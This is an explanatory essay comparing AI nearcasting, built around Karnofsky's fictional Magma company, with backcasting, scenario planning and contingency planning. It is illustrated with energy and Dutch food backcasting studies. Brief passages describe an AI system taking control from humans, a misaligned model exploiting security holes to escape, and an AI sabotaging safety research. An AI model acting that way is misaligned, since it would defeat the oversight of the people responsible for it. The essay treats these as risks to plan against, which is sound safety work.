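# AI nearcasting compared with backcasting, scenario planning and military contingency planning

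## What is AI nearcasting, and how does it differ from older planning methods?

AI nearcasting is a method of planning for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, for instance by automating scientific research. A nearcaster assumes that such AI arrives in a world much like today's and asks what people should do about it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2022. Planners in other fields had long used three comparable methods. In backcasting, they describe a future they want and work backwards to the present. In scenario planning, they test a strategy against several contrasting accounts of how the world could develop. In military contingency planning, they prepare for a specified crisis.

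Karnofsky came to nearcasting because he had grants to make but could name few actions that were clearly good. He thought advanced AI might make this the most important century in history, but much of what would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another, and its arrival date was uncertain by decades. Nearcasting sets aside much of this uncertainty by assumption. Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis* (2022) defines it as trying to answer key strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that key events happen "in a world that is otherwise relatively similar to today's". In one version, developers build transformative AI soon, with the methods that AI companies already favour.

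Karnofsky modelled the name "nearcasting" on the election "nowcast", which estimates who would win if people voted today. FiveThirtyEight ran a nowcast for the American presidential election of 2016, as 270toWin's *Electoral maps derived from FiveThirtyEight forecasts* shows. It also ran two models that estimated the result on 8 November, one from polls alone and one from polls together with economic and historical data. A nowcast is easier because it doesn't require guessing how opinion will change before the election. Karnofsky thought that imagining transformative AI today went a bit far, so he settled for imagining it in a world close to today's.

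*Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) breaks nearcasting into a series of questions. An analyst first asks what a near future would look like in which someone could build powerful AI, what goals people should have in it, what companies and governments could do, and what facts about that world would make those actions possible. To keep the nearcast from being a forecast, the analyst then asks how the real world will probably differ from the assumed one and how the goals and actions should change as a result.

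### The case for nearcasting, and the doubts

Karnofsky claims three benefits for nearcasting and calls all of them speculative. First, it gives planners a starting point. Once they know what they would do if transformative AI arrived in roughly today's world, they can ask which expected changes would alter their plans. Second, it focuses attention on worlds where transformative AI comes early, which are the most likely to resemble today's and would leave people the least time to react. Third, planners can repeat the exercise over the years and learn from how its conclusions change.

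The argument about time to react is the most important one. Stein-Perlman gives a general rule that supports it, which is to favour the possible worlds with the greatest product of probability and improvement. Improvement means how much better a world would go if people worked on it now. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 10 per cent, and preparation would raise the chance of a good outcome there by 5 percentage points. Suppose late arrival has a probability of 60 per cent, and preparation today would add only half a point. Preparing for early arrival then raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.5 points, compared with 0.3 for late arrival, so work today does more good when it goes to the less likely world. Some of the preparation for a late arrival can also wait, since people will still have time to do it. This reasoning assumes that the early world would resemble the present.

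The claim about learning is weaker, and Karnofsky himself declines to call the feedback loop good. Repeated nearcasts would show how advice changes as the world changes, but not whether the advice was right, because none of it is tested in a year when transformative AI does not arrive.

His larger reservation is that people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that the most impressive human knowledge has mostly come from observation and experiment. He therefore considers nearcasting far less trustworthy than good natural science, and expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards. He still defends the method because the stakes are enormous, the evidence for futurists' poor reputation is thin, and past futurists seldom followed what now looks like good forecasting practice, such as attaching probabilities to predictions. Some features of the future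 are also much easier to predict than others. Scientists can predict that the average global temperature will rise over the coming decades, but not whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. He offers only judgement as a way to tell which features of an AI scenario are easier to predict.

One early reader objected that election analysts and meteorologists had earned the word "nowcasting" by making successful forecasts with decent feedback and then extrapolating a little, while nearcasters had neither successful forecasts nor decent feedback. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The complaint that the name borrows prestige is fair, since FiveThirtyEight could compare its models with a real vote within months and no nearcaster can do anything similar. But Karnofsky had never defended the method on its record, so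 the complaint does little to weaken his case for it.

### The Magma scenario

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes a fictional AI company, Magma. The company and many of its circumstances come from an earlier analysis by Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can develop transformative AI within a year using "human feedback on diverse tasks", in which the system attempts many kinds of work, people approve or disapprove of the results, and training adjusts the system towards what people approve of. Magma can also delay deploying a system for 6 to 24 months for safety without much risk that someone else deploys a comparable one first. It may have this time because it is well ahead, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is.

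Little else has changed. Researchers may have improved the design of their models but still cannot see much of what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic effect. It cannot yet fully automate science, and the world economy is not growing by more than 30 per cent a year, which would be very roughly ten times the present rate.

These assumptions imply a somewhat faster transition than Karnofsky expects, though he does expect one much faster than most people imagine. If the world still looks ordinary a year before transformative AI, then nearly all the change from such AI must come after that point, and quickly. In a more gradual transition, growth would already be faster and laboratories partly automated by then. Karnofsky keeps the scenario partly because a company facing a few momentous decisions is easier to picture than one deciding many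 times a year whether to release a slightly more capable system. He also thinks that early arrival and a fast transition probably go together.

Magma's leaders face two dangers. If they deploy their system, it may pursue goals that nobody intended and take control away from humans, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If they hold back, somebody less careful may deploy a similar system, which he calls inaction risk. His advice aims to reduce both. Until Magma has AI powerful and safe enough to help, it should work on aligning its systems (making them reliably do what people intend), on security, on deals with other companies and on research that everyone can use. He also proposes a hypothetical international agency to monitor AI projects. He does not rank Magma's tasks because the ranking would depend on details that the scenario leaves open.

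The outcome depends heavily on those 6 to 24 months. In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional account of rapid AI progress, the leading company's rivals are only 3 to 9 months behind it. The time available for testing also depends on how cautious the rivals are. Cautious rivals would give Magma time even if they were close behind, but a company three months ahead of reckless competitors would have much less time than Magma has. People can also agree on every assumption and still disagree about the result. Two readers who extended the alignment scenario put Magma's chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI at 25 and 56 per cent, and warned that others would take such stories too seriously.

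Others have used the approach nonetheless. *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, a talk that borrows heavily from Karnofsky, judges directions in alignment research by how useful they would be in "the nearcast". Magma reappears in *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later safety plan. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes close to nearcasting in practice. It treats it as plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and therefore concentrates on safety measures that a company could quickly add to its current training methods.

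### Status-quo anchoring

Nearcasting risks status-quo anchoring, which means expecting the future to resemble the present too closely. Psychologists use "anchoring" for the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust too little. A nearcaster chooses the anchor on purpose and commits to adjusting the forecast later. Karnofsky planned to do this in a later essay, but a reader who takes only the list of recommendations skips that step.

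Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise a case in which nobody chose the anchor. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for commercial and foreign space programmes. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and preferred to assume that the centre would keep dominating the field. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, based on the traditional assumptions. In 2020 a SpaceX capsule carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station.

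The account comes from a study led by a NASA insider, so it is one participant's view of why colleagues resisted. Still, it illustrates how an organisation's "official future", the one its members take for granted, can survive a direct challenge. A nearcaster at least writes the assumption down so that other people can challenge it.

### The three older methods

Backcasting starts from a desired future. Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, in *Integrated Backcasting*, describe the method as stating desirable endpoints and assessing the steps necessary to reach them. Backcasters ask whether and how people could bring that future about, and care much less about how likely it is on present trends. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) tells officials to identify a range of potential futures first, because otherwise the future they desire may turn out to be a simple projection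 of today. AI strategists use a similar method that Stein-Perlman calls "theories of victory", in which the planner imagines that things went well and looks for the conditions that made the difference. Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents, also begins from a desired future but tells the story forwards, with a year-by-year account to 2040 in which the United States makes only good choices and everyone else behaves as they naturally would.

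As Chermack and colleagues explain, scenario planners typically write a small set of contrasting futures, each plausible and internally consistent, and describe what each would mean for the organisation. They then ask how a proposed strategy would fare in each. The scenarios are not predictions and need not be attractive. The Magma story is a scenario in the everyday sense, but it is only one, and a planner with only one scenario cannot tell whether a strategy is good or merely suits that scenario.

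Military staffs prepare a contingency plan before a crisis, so that they can adapt it and carry it out if a specified event occurs. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) distinguishes advance plans, which staffs write for potential threats, from response plans, which they write once an unexpected crisis is emerging. For both, staffs must allow for "a wilful adversary" who will change course to defeat the plan, and they keep revising the plan after issuing it. In American doctrine, according to National Defense University Press (2017), contingency plans are branches of the campaign plans that guide commands' everyday activity short of war, and the campaign should address the contingency plan's assumptions to reduce uncertainty.

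| | Nearcasting | Backcasting | Scenario planning | Contingency planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Today's world, with transformative AI close | A desired end state | Uncertain forces around an organisation | A specified threat or event |
| Number of futures | One, with adjustments afterwards | Usually one, sometimes a few | A small contrasting set | One triggering event per plan, with branches |
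| Wanted or merely possible? | Possible | Wanted | Possible | Possible, and usually feared |
| Is an opponent modelled? | In outline: careless rivals and misaligned AI | Usually not | Sometimes, as part of the surroundings | Yes, as someone who reacts |
| Who must act? | A leading AI company, perhaps with an oversight agency | Everyone whose help the target needs | The organisation that commissions the work | A commander and assigned forces |
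| What is produced? | Priorities for the crisis and useful actions now | A path of steps from the present to the target | Several futures and a strategy tested against them | A plan ready for adaptation and use |

### One question, four kinds of answer

Suppose an AI company is planning how to secure its model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts defences into security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, summarises them: level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 deals with cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a nation state has made a priority target.

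A nearcaster would put the company in Magma's position, with about a year to go and roughly the buildings, staff and suppliers that AI companies have now. Theft would be a very serious problem, because an incautious actor who stole the model's weights could deploy it with little further effort, and Magma would lose the months it had set aside for safety. Karnofsky also worries that a misaligned system could exploit security holes to escape, and he wants Magma to use AI to find and close them. A fortified data centre that takes three years to build would not be ready in time to help Magma. The nearcaster would therefore list the measures that the company could finish within the year, along with any slower work that it should begin today because a year would be too short.

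A backcaster given the same question would put the buildings back into the plan. The backcaster might set a target of level 5 protection by 2032, then work out what the company must have in place in 2031, in 2030 and so on back to the present. Slow items such as secure hardware would move to the front of the schedule, and chipmakers and governments would have to take some of the steps. The result is a dated sequence of steps, which may show that nobody can reach the target by 2032.

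A scenario planner would start with what the company does not control. In one future, a powerful state is determined to steal the weights. In another, the most likely thief is a bribed employee. In a third, competitors publish models almost as good, so secrecy gives little advantage. The company would test each proposed expense against all three futures. Tight limits on which employees can reach the weights might help in the first two, while the fortified data centre might justify its cost only against the determined state. The company would then judge which spending is worthwhile across the range of futures.

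A military contingency planner would want a specific opponent and event, such as a particular country's intelligence service copying a company's newest AI model. Staff would decide beforehand who has the authority to disconnect the data centre at three in the morning and who calls the government, and they would work out what the intruders will do once they realise that the company has noticed. They would then assign each task to a named person and rehearse. This produces a set of instructions to follow if the event occurs, but if the thief turns out to be an employee with a grudge, staff will have to rewrite many of them during the incident.

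## How does backcasting plan from a target future to the present?

Backcasting grew out of a dispute with energy forecasters. In the 1970s, they extended past trends, projected rapidly rising consumption and looked mainly to large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. According to *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007), the American energy analyst Amory Lovins instead assumed that future demand depends mainly on current policy decisions. He therefore thought a government would do better to describe the energy system it wants and ask which decisions would lead there. He called this "backwards-looking analysis". The low-demand, renewable energy futures he had in mind became known as soft energy paths.

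John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, gave the method its present name in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and turned Lovins's principles into a sequence of steps. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, mention an older way of planning from a goal, called normative forecasting, which Erich Jantsch recommended in 1967 for setting technological goals, with the Apollo space programme as an example. One agency was in charge of Apollo, whereas millions of people make the decisions in the energy systems that Lovins and Robinson were planning for, and that difference causes most of the method's later problems.

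### How forecasts make alternatives look infeasible

Robinson objected that energy forecasters build present institutions and present demand into the future. To estimate how much energy a country will use in 25 years, a forecaster starts from what it uses now and how fast that is growing. Those numbers reflect today's prices, building standards and habits, so the forecast carries them forward. Planners then treat the forecast as the amount that any alternative must supply, and alternatives that cannot supply it look infeasible. A planner might conclude that wind power is infeasible, for example, because of an assumption about demand.

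Damsø and his co-authors, for example, planned a fully renewable energy supply by 2050 for the Danish region of Zealand, which used 96 petajoules of energy in 2008. They expected demand to reach 187 petajoules by then if nobody intervened, while the region's own renewable resources could provide only about 129. A planner who took the 187 as given would have rejected the goal. However, they estimated that energy savings and more efficient equipment could reduce demand to 75 petajoules, which the region could supply even after conversion losses.

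The argument does not prove that the alternative will work. The 75 petajoules is an estimate too, and it assumes that people carry out the savings properly. What Robinson's argument does establish is that a forecast of demand cannot settle whether a different system is possible, because demand is one of the things the different system would change. (He also argued that people's responses can make a forecast obsolete, but this point does not depend on that one.)

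The problem continued after the forecasts of the 1970s. The Tyndall Centre (2026), a British climate research centre, reviewed more than 80 UK energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009 and concluded that the institutions that commission scenarios help determine which futures count as plausible, often without stating their assumptions.

### Robinson's steps

In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson proposed backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. The planner begins with goals and constraints. In Zealand the goal was a fully renewable supply by 2050, and one constraint ruled out imported biomass because growing it could damage land elsewhere. Omissions from the goal matter as much. The British government adopted a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 60 per cent by 2050, but Mander, Bows and colleagues (2008) point out in *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* that the figure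 excluded international aviation and shipping, two of the fastest-growing sources. Britain could therefore have met the target without making the cut it was meant to achieve.

The planner next describes the present system. For energy, this includes where each fuel comes from and who uses it. The planner also lists influences that the plan has to take as given, such as population growth. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) describes a version in which the planner also asks at this stage whether society could reach the goal without structural change. If it could, ordinary planning is enough.

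The planner then describes the end point in detail. In Robinson's 1982 version, the planner models the whole economy of the target year and works out how much energy it would need. Mander and her colleagues drew up several end points for Britain in 2050, all with the 60 per cent cut. Energy use ranged from 90 to 330 million tonnes of oil equivalent a year, compared with about 170 when they wrote. Britain could therefore meet the same target with energy use nearly halved or nearly doubled, but these two futures would require very different things of the public and the energy industry.

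The planner works backwards from the end point, asking at each stage what must already be in place for the next stage to be possible. Planners can easily skip this work. Mander and her colleagues found only two earlier sets of UK energy scenarios that used backcasting, and neither described the full transition, so readers could see what Britain might look like in 2050 but not how it would get there. According to Wilson and colleagues, some backcasters outline the path forward from the present with the end point in mind, rather than working backwards.

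Finally, the planner tests whether the path is physically, technically and economically feasible, and how it would affect people along the way. If the parts contradict each other, for example because two sectors rely on the same supply of biomass, the planner changes the end point or the path. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what social and political drawbacks each would have. Quist stresses that Robinson never meant the result as a blueprint. Robinson also thought planners could start from a future they wanted to avoid.

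### From 100 units to 10 in 25 years

Suppose a country's energy system emits 100 units of carbon dioxide a year and must emit only 10 a year in 25 years' time. If emissions fall by the same proportion *r* every year, then

100 × (1 − *r*)²⁵ = 10

so (1 − *r*) is the 25th root of 0.1, which is about 0.912. The required decline is therefore about 8.8 per cent a year. Multiplying 100 by 0.912 once for each year gives the milestones. The table compares them with a path on which emissions fall by the same amount each year, 3.6 units.

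| Year | Emissions, falling 8.8 per cent a year | Emissions, falling 3.6 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 63 | 82 |
| 10 | 40 | 64 |
| 15 | 25 | 46 |
| 20 | 16 | 28 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 |

Both paths reach the target. The second requires much smaller cuts in the first five years, but emissions would have to fall by more than a quarter in the final year. It also puts about 40 per cent more carbon dioxide into the air over the whole period, roughly 1,375 units against 980. Since carbon dioxide accumulates, a planner who cares about warming will prefer the first path.

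On that path, emissions must fall from 100 units to a milestone of 63 in the first five years. Suppose the country's equipment lasts 25 years, its ages are evenly spread, and owners replace whatever wears out with equipment that emits nothing. A fifth of the equipment wears out in five years, so replacement cuts emissions only to 80. The remaining 17 units of cuts have to come from closing working equipment early or using it less, and someone must decide within those five years who will pay for that.

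Construction takes time as well. If a new power plant needs four years from approval to operation, only plants approved in the first year can contribute to the year-5 milestone. Plants approved in the first five years will all be running by year 9, when emissions must already be down to about 44, a cut of 56 of the required 90 units. An ordinary coal plant approved in year 3 would start up in year 7 and, with a life of 25 years, would run until year 32. The government would have to refuse it or approve it only with an early closing date. The target of "down 90 per cent in 25 years" does not by itself show that the government must make these decisions so early.

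### Bringing in the people who must act

No one in the example could make all of those decisions alone. A ministry might refuse the coal plant, but it doesn't own the old ones, and it can't insulate people's houses without their consent. Early backcasters wrote mainly for governments and left this problem to them. Karl Dreborg, a Swedish researcher, argued in 1996 that the results should also reach political parties, local authorities, companies and the public. He thought that people's sense of what is possible could be a major obstacle to change, and that pictures of quite different futures might broaden it.

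In the 1990s, Dutch researchers brought those people into the exercise. The Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme aimed for a twentyfold improvement in environmental efficiency. The figure comes from the identity that environmental impact equals population times wealth per person times impact per unit of wealth. If population doubles and wealth per person rises fivefold, total wealth rises tenfold. Halving total impact would then require cutting the impact per unit of wealth to a twentieth of its original level. Officials at the participating ministries and some leading industries approved the target and a 40-year horizon before the individual studies began.

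Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt reviewed this participatory form in 2006, and Quist's five steps build partly on that work. Participants agree on the problem and their aims, develop a vision of the future, and work backwards from it. They then turn the path into an agenda of actions and try to get organisations to adopt it. These final stages are the main addition to Robinson's 1990 steps, which ended with an analysis of impacts. Companies, researchers, officials and public interest groups take part because they know things the analysts don't and some of them will have to carry out the agenda. Vergragt warned that a shared vision is not enough to get the agenda carried out, since people also have their own interests and reasons for taking part.

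### Does AI safety suit the method?

Dreborg thought backcasting was particularly useful when a complex, persistent problem calls for major change and dominant trends are part of the problem. His other conditions were that markets fail to deal with costs that fall on outsiders, and that the time horizon is long enough for radical alternatives to develop.

AI safety is a major problem for anyone who shares Karnofsky's worry that an AI system could take control away from humans. People disagree more about whether it calls for major change. Someone who expects companies to make their systems safe by improving present methods does not need a backcast because ordinary planning would be enough, which is the reason Kishita and his co-authors give.

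The condition about trends fits best. Companies compete to build more capable systems, and a company that slows down for safety may lose ground to a less careful one. If that trend continues, every company will face Magma's dilemma of whether to deploy or wait. A nearcaster accepts the competition as part of the scenario and asks what Magma should do, while a backcaster can describe a future in which companies no longer race and ask how they stopped. The condition about markets also holds, because a company that deploys an unsafe system collects the revenue, while most of the people it endangers are not its customers.

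Backcasting's main weakness here is its long time horizon. Robinson intended it for periods of 20 to 100 years, and Wilson and colleagues say it typically covers more than 30. Google DeepMind considers powerful AI plausible by 2030, and Magma has about a year. Backcasting is good at finding slow alternatives, such as new institutions or new kinds of hardware, but these take too long to develop in such short periods. The method is therefore more useful for AI governance over decades than for a company in Magma's position. It could still help if transformative AI comes late, or if the target is set some years after it arrives.

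The energy planner chose 25 years, but nobody working on AI safety can choose when transformative AI arrives. A backcaster can instead put milestones in the order they must happen, without assigning years. For example, the end point could be a safe handover, in which a company lets AI systems run most of its safety research. Before the handover, outside testers must be able to tell whether such a system is sabotaging the work. To learn how, they first need access to the company's most capable models, which the company or a legislature could decide to grant this year. But the sequence has no percentages, so it has no equivalent of the figure of 63 in year 5 to show that the work is falling behind.

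Plan A, a published AI proposal, completes several of Robinson's steps. It has a goal, an end date and a dated path, and it covers the middle years that the early British backcasts left out. Its story runs forwards in time, which matters little because some backcasters also work in that direction. Plan A only half completes the feasibility test. It explores how other governments might respond, but it assumes that America makes good choices, which leaves open whether an American government would make the first of them.

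### The impossible first step

The same gap appears in much of the older work, and it is the main objection to backcasting: a desirable end point can make it easy to overlook that the first step is impossible. Backcasters reach the present last, with a popular vision and a path that seems to lead there, and may assume that someone will start. Wilson and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that backcasts often have only a weak link to present policy. They found that practitioners had written much more about the method's merits and early stages than about how to choose actions at the end. The Zealand plan clearly has this problem. Its energy balance works on paper, but, as Damsø and colleagues acknowledge, the region has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry it out.

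Wilson and colleagues reply that backcasters must specify the incremental steps if they want "actual, rather than imaginary change". They propose treating the last stage as a decision problem. They designed the procedure for a project in which policy-makers from the Vancouver region explored scenarios for 2040. Participants first state what they want a policy to achieve, and separate what they value for its own sake from what is only a means to it. They then think up several policies, score each against those objectives and choose the best. In the emissions example, a government looking for the missing 17 units might compare paying owners to close old plants with taxing the plants' emissions. It would ask how much each policy would cut emissions by year 5, what it would cost, and whether the government has the legal power to adopt it.

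This reply works well when a single government can take the first step. If that step is impossible, the planners find out early, because nobody can name a policy that is both legal and large enough. They then know that they must find someone with more authority or change the path. The reply works less well when the first step needs several parties at once. Decision analysis, as Wilson and colleagues describe it, typically serves a single decision-maker over less than five years, while a backcast may need dozens of organisations to act for decades. Two governments considering a treaty to limit AI development could each follow the procedure in good faith and conclude that its best first step was to wait for the other.

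## What did energy and sustainability backcasting studies achieve?

A backcast can succeed in at least three ways. The future it describes can come about, the study can change somebody's decisions, or participants can learn something. Backcasters can fairly object to the first test, since Lovins and Robinson offered their futures as feasible, not as predictions. There is now some evidence about whether the futures in the oldest studies were feasible.

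### Lovins's soft path and the year 2000

Lovins published his soft path, a low-demand, renewable energy scenario for the United States, in 1976. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared his scenario and several conventional forecasts with actual US energy use in 2000. The conventional forecasts came from the Interior Department, the research organisation Resources for the Future, and the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson. The comparison is in exajoules. An exajoule is a thousand petajoules, or roughly ten times what the Danish region of Zealand used in 2008.

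| Forecast or scenario | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 | 37 per cent too high |
| Interior Department, 1972 | 201 | 95 per cent too high |
| Interior Department, revised 1975 | 172 | 67 per cent too high |
| Lovins's soft path, 1976 | Close to the actual figure | Very small |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63 per cent too high |
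| Actual use | 103 | |

In 1972 the Interior Department assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6 per cent a year, much as it had for two decades. An oil embargo followed in 1973 and a second price shock in 1979. Americans began to use energy more efficiently, and consumption stopped rising in step with the economy. According to *Energy in Retrospect*, most forecasters of the time expected demand of about 115 quads (121 exajoules) in 1985. The country used only 87 even in 1990.

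Hudson and Jorgenson are harder to excuse, because they wrote after the embargo and their assumed prices for oil and electricity in 2000 were about right. Economists like them estimated from past data how energy use responds to prices and incomes, then assumed that the relationship would hold for decades. Such models give the right total for 2000 only if an analyst enters prices several times higher than the real ones. This is status-quo anchoring, but it is harder to notice because the anchor is a set of equations. Lovins complained that such extrapolations had a "fixed structure and no limits". *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy*, a book chapter that defends energy modelling overall, accepts his criticism as largely accurate.

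Lovins's own total was almost exactly right, but some of that was luck. In his scenario energy use was falling by the 1990s, while actual use rose from 87 to 103 exajoules over the decade, and the two happened to meet around 2000. Ten years earlier his figure must have been at least 16 exajoules too high. Resources for the Future had similar luck with its forecast for 1980, which was about right because its underestimate of growth in the 1960s was cancelled out by its failure to foresee the embargoes.

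He overestimated renewable supply. His scenario had renewables providing 26 per cent of American energy in 2000, but their actual share was 7 per cent. It also had no nuclear power left by then, but American reactors were still running. The fuel shares that Craig and colleagues list are rough, since they do not add up to 100 per cent for either the scenario or the actual year, but the gap in renewables is much too large to be explained by rounding.

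Someone who anchored on the present in 1976 would therefore have been badly wrong about demand but roughly right that the country would still run mainly on fossil fuels. The outcome supports Robinson's complaint about forecasts, since a planner who took 201 exajoules as given would have called a 103-exajoule economy infeasible, yet the United States ended up with one. High prices and better efficiency were not enough to bring renewables to 26 per cent, though this doesn't show that such a share was impossible.

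### Did the soft path change decisions?

Energy experts at the time considered Lovins's work influential, including those who thought its quality was poor. Craig and colleagues describe a survey in which Martin Greenberger and his co-authors asked nearly 200 energy experts to grade 14 energy studies from A to E for quality, attention and influence. They divided the experts into "traditionalists", who favoured growth and nuclear power, and "reformists", who favoured conservation and renewables. The traditionalists gave Lovins an E for quality and an A for influence, while the reformists gave him an A minus for both. The traditionalists gave a large National Academy of Sciences study a B for quality, but both groups gave it a D for influence.

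These grades measure a reputation for influence and do not identify a law or power station that would have been different without Lovins. Craig and colleagues describe more definite effects from another kind of study. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had an air conditioner, so analysts at the California Energy Commission reasoned that electricity demand could not keep growing as it had. Their technical work eventually shaped state and then federal law, and utilities cancelled orders for many power plants. To find out whether a backcast had effects like these, someone has to ask the organisations involved what they did next.

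### Three Dutch projects, years later

Quist did this for three Dutch backcasting projects on food. He did his fieldwork mainly in 2004 and 2005, about five to ten years after the projects ended. He read project documents and interviewed participants, people who had tried to continue the work, and outside experts. He picked the projects partly because he already knew that two had led to a good deal of further activity and one had not. He had also worked on two of them, as a junior member of the protein team and as the person who ran the household project. He reports the household project as the failure, which is somewhat reassuring.

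| | Novel protein foods | Multiple land use | Household nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1993–1996 | 1994–1997 | 1998–2000 |
| Budget | About €2 million | About €2 million | About €200,000 |
| Visions worked out in detail | One | One | Three |
| Backing from senior officials and managers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual champions | Two | Two | None |
| What participants contributed | Time, money and research | Time, money and research | Attendance at workshops |
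| What followed | Research worth about €1.5 million and company development worth €5–10 million | A regional programme worth €5–10 million, and similar plans elsewhere | Three proposals that nobody funded |

The protein project looked for meat substitutes that consumers would like as much as meat. Its vision, according to teaching slides from TU Delft (2007), was that these foods would replace 40 per cent of meat by 2040. Its main successor was Profetas, a research programme that ran from 1999 to 2004 with fifteen doctoral and postdoctoral projects and money from five companies. The Profetas researchers dropped the 40 per cent target and concentrated on green peas. Environment ministry officials found the long-term vision too abstract for making policy and turned it into support for vegetarian products that shops could sell immediately. Quist found throughout that people kept the core idea,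 that non-meat protein would matter in future diets, and changed the rest to suit their organisations.

It is hard to say how much of this the project caused. In 2005 the dairy company Campina launched Valess, a meat substitute, with a €3 million marketing campaign. Quist counts Valess among the project's effects, and Campina had attended one of the project's early meetings. But an independent cook invented the product and sold Campina the patent, and Quist could not confirm any link with the project. The company total in the table therefore probably includes money that Campina would have spent anyway.

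In the land-use project, farmers, water managers and officials planned how the same countryside could serve agriculture, nature, recreation and water supply. They tested the idea in the Winterswijk region, where 50 to 100 organisations and individuals joined the programme that followed. Planners wrote some of its principles into regional plans, and the province, the water board and the water company changed some of their practices. Quist credits the project only in part, because those bodies were already doing related work.

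The household project produced three visions, centred on intelligent kitchens, eating out, and local green food. Participants liked them enough to form alliances and draft proposals, one of which reached a funder's shortlist. When the funders turned the proposals down, the alliances broke up and the visions faded. Researchers had used the same method in Britain and Hungary. In Britain the follow-up came mainly from the research group that had run the exercise, and its attempts to involve companies failed.

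The household project did better on learning. Quist looked for what he calls higher order learning, in which people change their view of what the problem is or which solutions deserve priority. He found it among individual participants in all three projects, but groups of participants moved towards compatible views only in the protein and land-use projects. So individual learning was fairly easy to produce and did not reliably lead to action. The evidence is soft because it rests largely on what participants recalled learning when interviewed years later.

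### What went with lasting effects

Quist found that both projects with substantial follow-up had senior people who protected them, champions, participants who contributed money or research, and a single vision. He shows how some of these helped the protein project. Senior ministry officials and company research directors backed it without controlling its daily work, which gave the team room to experiment. Its manager promoted the idea in the food industry, and the founder of the wider programme promoted it among scientists and officials. In 1995 the Dutch research council wanted a topic for a new environmental programme. The wider programme's chair was in the small group that discussed the options, and Profetas grew out of that discussion.

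The finding about single visions is the most surprising, given how often planners are told to consider several futures. Quist suggests that a single vision holds together a more focused group and makes it easier for organisations to adopt the idea as their own. The land-use project had also begun with several visions, but the organisers sent all but one to separate projects with different participants. Having a single vision seems to matter by the time people work out the details and look for money. One attractive future may be better for getting people to act, even if scenario planners are right to want several for testing a strategy.

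Participants' control over the exercise mattered less than theories of public participation would suggest. They had little say over the process in any of the three projects. In the household project they had great influence over the content of the visions, but this had little effect. In the protein project only a small group had that much influence, and only early on.

This evidence does not establish what caused the follow-up. Quist lists eleven differences between the two successful projects and the household project, and all eleven favoured the successful ones. For instance, the successful projects had ten times the budget, which alone might explain why they hired good managers, attracted senior backers and had time to develop one vision properly. When Quist calls a proposition "confirmed", he means that it fits his three cases. He acknowledges that these cases do not allow him to rank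 the factors or say how they depend on one another.

Two of the comparisons are also less informative than they look. Quist says that visions with a strong "orientation" led to more follow-up, but he measures orientation partly by whether the vision mobilised people and resources, which is close to what follow-up means. The European Union, which paid for the household project, had not accepted implementation as a main aim of a research project. The organisers concentrated on developing the method, so it is unsurprising that they had less implementation to show.

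Quist's wider list of Dutch projects allows a rough comparison. The programme behind the protein and land-use projects ran ten others in its first term, also with support from the ministries. Quist gave none of the ten as high a preliminary rating for follow-up as the protein and land-use projects, and a project on sustainable offices apparently led to nothing, so ministry support was not enough. Two later exercises rated well. They took place inside a large agricultural research organisation that had considerable influence over funding for follow-up projects. This suggests that it helps to involve the people who control that funding, though Quist did not study those exercises in depth.

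### Outside events and vested interests

Even the successful projects depended on events that their organisers could not control. Boekos, then the main Dutch supplier of meat substitutes, had joined Profetas, was developing new protein foods and had led one of the household proposals. In 2001 a meat company bought Boekos and ended its non-meat business, which removed a leading partner from two of the three projects. Dutch supermarkets began a price war in 2003 that made meat very cheap, and the chemicals and food company DSM postponed the launch of a protein made from mould. An outbreak of pig disease and European market rules hindered the land-use project.

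Reliance on public money was another weakness. Most funding for follow-up came from ministries and research councils, and companies spent heavily only when they had a product close to sale. The agriculture ministry helped pay for Profetas but later decided to leave meat substitutes to the market. Quist attributes this partly to concern for the meat industry, which the ministry considered economically important.

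By the time he finished in 2007, the results were still confined to what he calls niches: research groups, a few products, and pilot schemes. Sales of meat substitutes were growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, but their share was below 5 per cent. Meat producers had hardly fought back, because they did not yet see the new foods as serious competition.

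## How did Shell's scenario planners challenge the future that managers took for granted?

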